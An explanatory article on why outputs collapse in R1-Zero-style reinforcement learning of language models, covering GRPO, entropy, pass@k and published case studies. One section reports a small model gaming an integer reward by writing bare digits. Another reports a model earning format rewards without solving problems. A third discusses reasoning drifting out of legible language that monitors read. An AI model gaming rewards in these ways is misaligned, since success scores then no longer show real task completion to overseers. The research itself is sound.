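# Exploration instability in R1-Zero-style reinforcement learning: why outputs collapse and what stabilises them

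## What is R1-Zero-style training, and how does a model explore in it?

R1-Zero-style training improves a large language model's reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The model answers questions in mathematics, programming or science, a program checks each final answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the correct ones become more likely. The training uses no worked solutions. The name comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

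Developers more often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate responses that people wrote or selected, and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied DeepSeek's recipe to several open base models, uses the term "zero RL" for reinforcement learning without that first stage. Zero RL is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which may start from any model. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that imitation can hold a model back, because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking steps that a model would benefit from learning.

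Without the examples, the model can find better reasoning only among the responses it already produces by chance, and each update changes what it produces. Training can therefore destroy the variety it depends on. Responses to one question may become nearly identical, shrink to a bare answer, repeat themselves up to the length limit or turn into gibberish. Exploration instability is a collective name for these failures, and the mechanics of a single training step explain much of how they arise.

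### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of questions. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a probability distribution over the next token given the question and the text so far. Sampling software uses the policy to generate several complete responses to each question. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of 16.

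Next, a program scores every rollout. For a mathematics question, it compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to check this way. The accuracy score depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached through bad reasoning gets the same score as one reached through good reasoning.

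The algorithm then turns scores into advantages, which measure how a rollout did relative to the rest of its group. The formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The four positive values and the twelve negative ones cancel exactly. Other splits give quite different values:

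| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A single success among fifteen failures earns a large advantage, so the method strongly reinforces rare successes. When all 16 rollouts are correct or all are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and the question gives no reward signal. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so software typically adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Some training recipes discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of the algorithm that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Many runs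 also add a separate reward for correct formatting, so a group in which every answer is wrong can still produce a signal, but only about formatting.

The last step is to update the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, simplifies the update to the direction in which to move the weights to make a given token more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. Here that number is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too.

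### The GRPO objective

The algorithm behind these steps is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. That work did not do zero RL. It applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, with a learned model supplying the rewards, and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then carried the algorithm over to a base model. Training maximises this quantity:

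$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\big(L_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

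The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ for the policy with those weights. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over questions q and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- G is the number of rollouts in a group, o_i is the i-th rollout, |o_i| is its length in tokens, and o_{i,t} is its t-th token. The notation o_{i,<t} means everything in the rollout before that token.
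- J_i is the contribution of one rollout, an average over its tokens. L_{i,t} is the part of a token's contribution that depends on the reward.
- Â_i is the advantage of the rollout.
- ρ_{i,t} is the importance ratio: the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the version of the policy that sampled it. It starts at 1 and moves away as updates accumulate.
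- The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. ε is a small number that the developer chooses.
- D_{i,t} estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the policy with π_ref, the reference model, which is a frozen copy from earlier in training. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this drift.

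The clip is meant to keep updates small, but it also affects how fast variety disappears. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it. If the rollout was correct, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.36 (a ratio of 1.2) and is flat beyond that, so this sample stops pushing the probability up. If the rollout was wrong, the downward push stops at 0.24 (a ratio of 0.8). The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it can still correct a token that has moved the wrong way. For example, if other updates lower the probability of a token from a correct rollout to 0.20, the unclipped term is smaller and pushes the probability back up.

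It has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling. Because sampling long responses is slow, larger runs commonly split a round of rollouts into portions and make an update on each in turn. By the last portion, the policy has moved away from the version that generated the rollouts, so the updates are off-policy.

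The KL term is zero when the policy and reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.1, the term is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. Researchers disagree about how much the term helps prevent collapse. A policy can drift far from its starting point over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek-AI periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. This lets the policy keep changing while limiting how far it moves between replacements.

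GRPO differs from its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), mainly in its baseline. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. This is hard for long reasoning because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need the second network. When DeepSeek-AI compared the two on MATH, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but came close after tuning. The main reasons to use GRPO are therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and is more convenient.

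Published GRPO runs vary in the formula they optimise. The version above averages over the tokens in each response, then over responses. *SimpleRL-Zoo* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long responses more weight and so affects how response length changes during training. *Reasoning Curriculum* does the same and also drops the KL term, with the stated aim of encouraging exploration.

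### Exploration by sampling

Exploration in reinforcement learning means trying actions whose value the learner does not yet know. A robot or a game-playing program may have a dedicated mechanism for this, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but standard GRPO does not. All its exploration comes from picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The usual way to control this randomness is the sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution.

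A line of reasoning can therefore earn a reward only if it happens to appear in a group. If it has probability p in a single rollout, it appears at least once among G rollouts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With 16 rollouts, a line of reasoning with probability 0.01 appears about 15% of the time, and one with probability 0.001 appears about 1.6% of the time. The 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used would raise these figures to about 47% and 6%, but require four times as much sampling. The formula also shows why lost variety is hard to recover. If training pushes a useful approach from 0.01 down to 0.001, it appears roughly a tenth as often and has roughly a tenth as many chances to earn the reward that would restore it. At a probability of one in a million, it would almost never be sampled.

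R1-Zero-style training depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek-AI attributed part of its success to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which let the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Researchers track variety during training mainly through policy entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual definition for the token at position t, with a sum over every token v in the vocabulary 𝒱:

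$$\mathcal{H}_t=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})$$

The entropy reported for a run at a given point in training is an average over many positions and rollouts. With natural logarithms, a position where two tokens are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has probability 0.99, the entropy is 0.06, and if a single token is certain, it is zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term entropy collapse for a large drop in entropy during training to a very low level, with probability concentrated on a small subset of tokens.

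*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths that a model can sample, but the proxy is loose. Small uncertainties add up over a long response, so even at an average entropy of 0.1 per token, two 1,000-token rollouts are very unlikely to match word for word. Yet they may differ only in phrasing and follow the same plan to the same mistake. Very low entropy implies that rollouts are alike, but moderate or high entropy is weaker evidence that the model is trying different ideas.

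A second measure, pass@k, looks at results instead of probabilities. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this expression over problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

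The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct answer. For 16 answers with 4 correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.73. Their largest model solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because diversity helps only when the model has multiple attempts.

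Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. Suppose one model solves every problem a quarter of the time, while another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but the first has a pass@16 of 99% and the second has a pass@16 of 25%. This difference also matters for training, because pass@16 is the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct one. The first model would get a useful signal from nearly every question, while the second would get none because its rollouts for each question would be either all correct or all wrong.

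### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The run that gave the method its name started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek described the work in January 2025, and *Nature* published it that September. The run used two rule-based rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in a designated pair of tags. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic problems, as well as programming tasks. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1 and trained the model for 10,400 steps.

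Over that time the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The model also had flaws, such as mixing Chinese and English in one response, so DeepSeek added supervised examples and further stages of training to produce the better-known DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the same test. Most of the gain in competition mathematics had come from reinforcement learning on the base model.

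The "zero" in R1-Zero refers to the absence of supervised fine-tuning, but a base model may still have been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though it had not added such material on purpose. The run shows how much reinforcement learning can draw out of a strong base model, but gives less evidence about what the same procedure would do with a weak one.

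### Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) applied the method at a larger scale. The team, from Renmin University of China, Ant Group and Tsinghua University, trained two base models. The larger has 1 trillion parameters, with 63 billion active per token, and the smaller has 104 billion, with 7.4 billion active. As in DeepSeek's run, the team sampled 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1, and each rollout could earn one point for accuracy and one for format.

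Training of the larger model went through four phases:

1. Reinforcement learning from the base model, with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and a length limit that rose in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.
2. Self-distillation. The team collected short correct responses from the trained model, removed redundant passages and fine-tuned the original base model on the result.
3. More reinforcement learning, without the KL penalty and with a loss that gives long responses no extra weight.
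4. A last round of reinforcement learning with three levels of question difficulty, each with its own length limit, to teach the model to adapt the length of its reasoning.

Only the first phase is strictly zero RL, since the later ones build on a fine-tuned model. After that phase, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. Self-distillation raised its score to 92.3%, and the second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 93.5%. The smaller model scored 71.2% after its first phase, even though it trained for about 5,200 steps and the larger one for 3,600.

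Ring-Zero differs from DeepSeek's recipe in two ways that affect comparisons. It computes advantages as GRPO does, but its objective keeps tokens with large importance ratios in the update at a capped weight, whereas GRPO's clip can exclude them. It also switched from rules to another language model to judge answers once the questions became too hard for rules to check reliably.

Tang and colleagues also ran many ablations, which are comparison runs that change one component at a time. Among other things, they varied the algorithm (trying four), the KL penalty, the format reward, the length limit and the group size. Groups of 32 rollouts per question gave the fastest progress per training step and groups of 8 the fastest per hour, and the team settled on 16. They ran all these ablations on the 104-billion-parameter model because they had limited computing power. The results are some of the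 most detailed evidence on what makes zero RL collapse, but whether the trillion-parameter model would have failed under the same conditions is untested.

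## What does collapse look like, and where has it been reported?

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several different failures, and a run can suffer one without the others. Five of them recur in reports on R1-Zero-style training and related methods:

| Failure | What a reader of the outputs sees | What the training logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rollouts | Nearly the same wording and the same answer in every response to a question | Policy entropy close to zero; identical rewards within most groups |
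| Length collapse | A bare answer or a few words, with no reasoning | A sharp drop in average response length while accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Runaway length | Repeated phrases or aimless text up to the token limit | A rising share of truncated responses while accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Mixed-language or nonsensical text | Changes of language within a response, or strings of words without meaning | Often nothing, unless the team measures the share of words in the intended language |
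| Training crash | Wrong or unusable answers to questions that the model used to solve | A sudden fall in reward after a period of progress |

Most of these signals also appear in healthy runs. Entropy falls whenever a model becomes more confident, including when that confidence is justified. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents that work with text and images, therefore counts a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only when reward also plateaus. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six RLVR objectives at two model sizes and found that entropy curves did not reliably show which runs were more accurate. Failed responses also had higher token entropy than successful ones, so high entropy may partly reflect confusion.

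A rising reward can also be misleading. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If a run's entropy falls and then shoots up, Verma recommends first looking at entropy, the spread of rewards and response length together.

Average response length is just as easy to misread, because it can rise when more responses are cut off at the token limit, even if the others get no longer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* therefore also logs the share of responses that hit the limit before finishing and the average length of those that stop normally. (The paper calls this share the "clip ratio", but it is unrelated to the clip in the GRPO objective.) Suppose that 95 of 100 responses stop after 1,000 tokens and five reach a limit of 8,192. The average is about 1,360 tokens. If 20 responses reach the limit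 and the rest still stop after 1,000, the average rises to about 2,440, which could be mistaken for longer reasoning. Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average length changed mainly with the share of truncated responses.

Base models often fail to stop after answering, so the share of truncated outputs may start high and fall as the models learn to stop. Average length can drop in the same period without length collapse. A rise in the share of truncated outputs later in training is more worrying.

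### DeepSeek's large and small models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer throughout training rather than collapsing into short text. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The paper also reports language mixing and poor readability.

The growth came with better results. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rising from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times as frequent, but this is weaker evidence because *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that such keywords are poor indicators of actual checking and backtracking.

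DeepSeek's earlier attempts with smaller models failed. Neither a 7-billion-parameter dense model nor a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not give better answers. The team then saw substantial gains with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the success of reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

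Another run in the same paper complicates that conclusion. Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, was trained for about 10,000 updates and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Another 7-billion-parameter model had failed, so this result suggests that pretraining matters as well as size.

### Bare digits from very small models

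The clearest case of simplistic output comes from much smaller models. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. All three were already instruction-tuned, so this was RLVR but not zero RL. The main experiments made one pass through 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 16 rollouts per question, a limit of 200 tokens and three random seeds.

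The standard reward gave credit for a correct answer, for placing the answer inside the required tags, and for including an integer, since GSM8K answers are whole numbers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this led to length collapse. Responses shrank drastically, some to only about 10 tokens, while the integer reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write almost nothing but digits, which satisfied the integer rule without solving the problem.

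Falcon3-1B-Instruct failed differently. It quickly learned to earn the format rewards, but its correctness reward did not improve, which Le and colleagues call reward mode collapse. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32.9% to 10.9%, and even its best checkpoint averaged only 16.3%. Some of that drop may reflect worse formatting rather than worse arithmetic, because the test marked any answer outside the prescribed format as wrong.

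The table gives GSM8K accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three seeds. The "length reward" column shows a variant that adds a reward based on response length, and Memory-R+ is the team's own remedy.

| Model | Before training | Standard reward | Length reward | Memory-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27.8% | 27.5% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| Falcon3-1B-Instruct | 32.9% | 10.9% | 35.3% | 34.0% |
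| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.3% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 40.5% |

Llama improved under the same reward that severely degraded Falcon's performance. The length reward also had unpredictable effects. With the Qwen model, it lengthened responses to the token limit on GSM8K but shortened them on a set of harder problems.

Le and colleagues attribute the collapses to the scarcity of correct answers. A tiny model rarely earns the correctness reward, while the format rewards are easy to get, and the model has no mechanism for deliberately trying something else. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes a minor reward as strong as the main one whenever the main one does not vary. If all 16 rollouts are wrong and four of them earn the integer reward, those four get an advantage of +1.73, the same as four correct answers would get if correctness were the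 only reward.

All three models solved more than a quarter of the GSM8K test before training, so correct answers may not have been so rare. Yet Llama, which solved 26.3%, earned no correctness reward in training until the team added a worked example to each prompt, probably because the reward program could not extract Llama's answers from the expected format. If so, the shortage of reward came at least partly from formatting rather than weak arithmetic.

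Memory-R+ adds a reward that can distinguish between two wrong answers. A separate small model converts questions and responses into vectors, and the system stores successful and failed responses separately. For a new response with vector a, it looks up the most similar past question or questions and calculates

$$R_{\text{exploit}}=-\lVert a-c\rVert,\qquad R_{\text{explore}}=1-\max_j\,\cos(a,f_j)$$

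where c is the average vector of the stored successes and the f_j are the vectors of the stored failures. The first reward is higher for responses that resemble past successes, and the second for responses that differ from past failures. The system rescales both against their recent values and adds them to the ordinary reward.

No run with Memory-R+ collapsed. On Falcon, however, it ended only 1.1 points above the untrained model, so there it mainly prevented damage. The length reward did slightly better. The team also measured how much three responses to the same question differed in meaning, using the Qwen model and 100 geometry questions. The score was 9.0 before training, 8.6 after training with the standard reward and 9.3 with Memory-R+. The differences fit the team's argument but are small, and the team deliberately used a seed without a collapse for this comparison.

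### Ten base models and one case of gibberish

*SimpleRL-Zoo* tested zero RL on ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Six came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the others were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model trained on about 8,000 GSM8K and MATH problems whose difficulty matched its ability. The reward depended only on correctness. The team sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 questions at a time, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, a clip of ε = 0.2 and a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001, or 0.001 for models above 14 billion parameters).

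Accuracy rose for all ten models and response length for nine. In most runs fewer than 5% of responses hit the limit.

Unlike the runs of Le and colleagues, training the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 49.5% on GSM8K and from 15.8% to 34.4% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Small size therefore does not make collapse inevitable. The cause of the difference can't be isolated, because the two projects used different starting checkpoints, token limits and format rewards, among other things. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored zero on AIME 2024 both before and after training. DeepSeek judged its failed small models mainly by AIME, so it could have missed gains on easier problems, although the repetition it saw was a real fault.

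Mistral-7B-v0.1 was the exception among the ten models. A large share of its responses hit the token limit, and the average length of those that stopped normally fluctuated widely. When the team read the responses, it found gibberish in a mixture of languages, which the plot of average length alone had not revealed. Behaviours such as verification and backtracking became more common in several other models, but not in this one.

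Yet this model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. A model that wrote only gibberish could hardly reach 75%, so the gibberish probably affected only some responses or some stages of training. A benchmark average can therefore improve during a run even when some of the outputs are unreadable.

### Language mixing

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing is a different problem from Mistral's gibberish, though the two can look alike in a log. A response that switches between Chinese and English may still contain a sound argument. DeepSeek-AI suspects that the mixing comes from the pretraining data, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. A reward for the final answer does not penalise switching between them.

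Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined when language mixing appears during training. They gave models from different training stages the same 500 MATH problems in Chinese and in English and counted language switches in the responses, ignoring formulas. When the problems were in Chinese, 14.8% of responses from the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched language at least once, compared with 8.8% from its instruction-tuned version and 77.4% from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with RLVR. Mixing was rare when the problems were in English.

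Checkpoints from a single training run are better evidence of RLVR's effect than a comparison of finished models, which can't separate RLVR from everything else that changed between them. In a smaller model, Li and colleagues found that language mixing increased during reinforcement learning and that mixed responses did better than single-language ones in the same group. GRPO therefore reinforces the mixing along with whatever made those responses correct.

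Mixing languages may help a model reason. When the team blocked English tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese problems, accuracy on the MATH sample fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. Blocking tokens also forces a model away from the text it would normally write, which could itself lower accuracy, so the 5.6-point drop may overstate the benefit of mixing.

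Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in 27.1% of its responses to Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, in which R1 mixes languages less. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at random.

DeepSeek's remedy, which it used for DeepSeek-R1 and not for R1-Zero, was a language-consistency reward:

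$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The team added this to the other rewards. To measure its effect, they ran reinforcement learning with and without it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and remained stable with it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. *DeepSeek-R1* accepts that loss in exchange for readable text. However, the formula only counts words, so a response that repeats one English sentence up to the token limit would get full marks for an English question.

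### Language drift

Text can become strange without changing language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this more general problem, which matters for safety because people and monitoring software read a model's written reasoning to judge what it is doing. They define the drift of a policy π as its average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

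Here x is a question, and P_HL is the unknown distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write for it. The paper proves three results:

- RLVR allows unlimited drift. The proof blends the starting model with an artificial policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the artificial policy's share grows, expected reward never falls below its starting value, but the probability of every human-like line of reasoning shrinks towards zero and the divergence grows without bound.
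- Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit on drift, because it keeps the model close to a fixed set of texts that is itself a finite distance from human language.
- For any cap on drift during RLVR, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward.

The proofs assume that vocabulary and text lengths are finite, that human writers and models give every possible text a nonzero probability, and that the reward depends only on the final answer. They treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as any sequence whose fit to its examples never gets worse. They do not include a KL penalty.

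Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their RLVR result shows only that the reward does not prevent drift, and does not show that training causes it. Their claim that a cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward also needs care, because it holds even for a model whose reasoning stays in plain English. The best possible policy gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, and since people sometimes give wrong answers, the divergence is infinite. If the model instead gives wrong answers a small nonzero probability, the effect can be tiny. For example, if people give a certain wrong answer 1% of the time and the model gives it one time in a million, that answer adds only 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or about 0.09, to the drift. The theorem therefore establishes that a cap lowers the achievable reward, but not by how much. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong,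 a model that wrote human-like reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using words in a changed sense.

The experiments compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K for three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each combination had five seeds, for 30 runs. To measure legibility, the team cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models then predicted the final answer from each fragment without the question.

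For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning, even when the checkpoints had similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning than their fine-tuned counterparts, which suggests that the RLVR runs diverged from one another.

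With only three small models, novelty is hard to separate from other differences between the model families. The legibility test also gives a low score to reasoning that leaves the decisive calculation to its last line, even if every sentence is clear. The drift was far milder than Mistral's gibberish. In one example, the Llama model described a $100 grooming bill as the total cost of the dog, applied the 30% discount and still got the correct $70.

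## Why does rewarding correct answers reduce variety?

Rollouts can lose variety even when the reward program scores every answer correctly. If a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, ordinary policy-gradient training strengthens the more common one faster, and the rarer one can lose probability despite earning the same reward.

### Entropy change as a covariance

A language model gives each possible next token v a raw score z_v, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

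$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The same formula applies if v stands for a whole response or strategy. Raising one logit makes that option more likely and every other option less likely. Differentiating the entropy ℋ with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal H}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_v\,(\log\pi_v+\mathcal H)$$

The average log-probability under the policy is −ℋ. Raising a logit therefore lowers entropy if the option's log-probability is above average, and increases entropy if it is below average. A training update changes many logits at once, each by a small amount Δz_v. Adding up the effects gives

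$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\sum_v\pi_v(\log\pi_v+\mathcal H)\,\Delta z_v=-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. So entropy falls when the logits that rise most belong to options that were already likely. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small updates. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the formula from earlier work by Jiacai Liu and used it to explain entropy collapse.

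The next step is to find how reinforcement learning changes the logits. Under the basic policy gradient, the expected change is

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\pi_v A_v$$

where η is the step size and A_v is the advantage, here the option's reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor π_v appears because the model samples likely options more often and so reinforces them more often. Entropy falls if likely options tend to have high advantages, which is the usual situation for a model that already gets many answers right. It increases if the rewards favour unlikely options.

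The derivation assumes that the logits in each context can move independently. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update made for one question also changes the model's answers to other questions.

### Two correct strategies and a wrong one

Suppose a model attempts a problem using strategy A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Only A and B give the correct answer. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.1 and C has an advantage of −0.9. With a step size of 1, the policy gradient changes the three logits by 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09.

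Entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.874 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). The covariance formula predicts a drop of 0.0238, and the actual drop is 0.0237. An option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise across all options. B's probability also falls, from 0.300 to 0.298, because its logit rises by only 0.03, while the average rise is 0.036.

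The loss is tiny in one step but builds up, as the table shows. The natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. It changes each logit by ηA_v, without the factor π_v.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Entropy | Entropy among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 | 0.637 |
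| One policy-gradient step | 0.614 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| One natural-gradient step | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 | 0.777 | 0.637 |
| Policy gradient, small steps until C reaches 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Natural gradient, small steps until C reaches 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

By the time the model is 99% accurate, the policy gradient has widened the odds of A against B from 2:1 to about 4:1, and they keep widening as long as C has any probability. The natural gradient keeps the odds at exactly 2:1 because it raises both logits by the same amount. Its first step lowers total entropy more than the policy gradient's does, but only because it lowers C's probability much more. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use the natural gradient for language models because it takes too much computation.

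A fall in entropy is ambiguous, as the last two columns show. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete responses into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, variety among correct responses and variety among wrong ones. In the first policy-gradient step above, most of the change comes from greater certainty that the answer will be correct. The loss of variety among correct responses is much smaller at first, but it's the part that matters for exploration.

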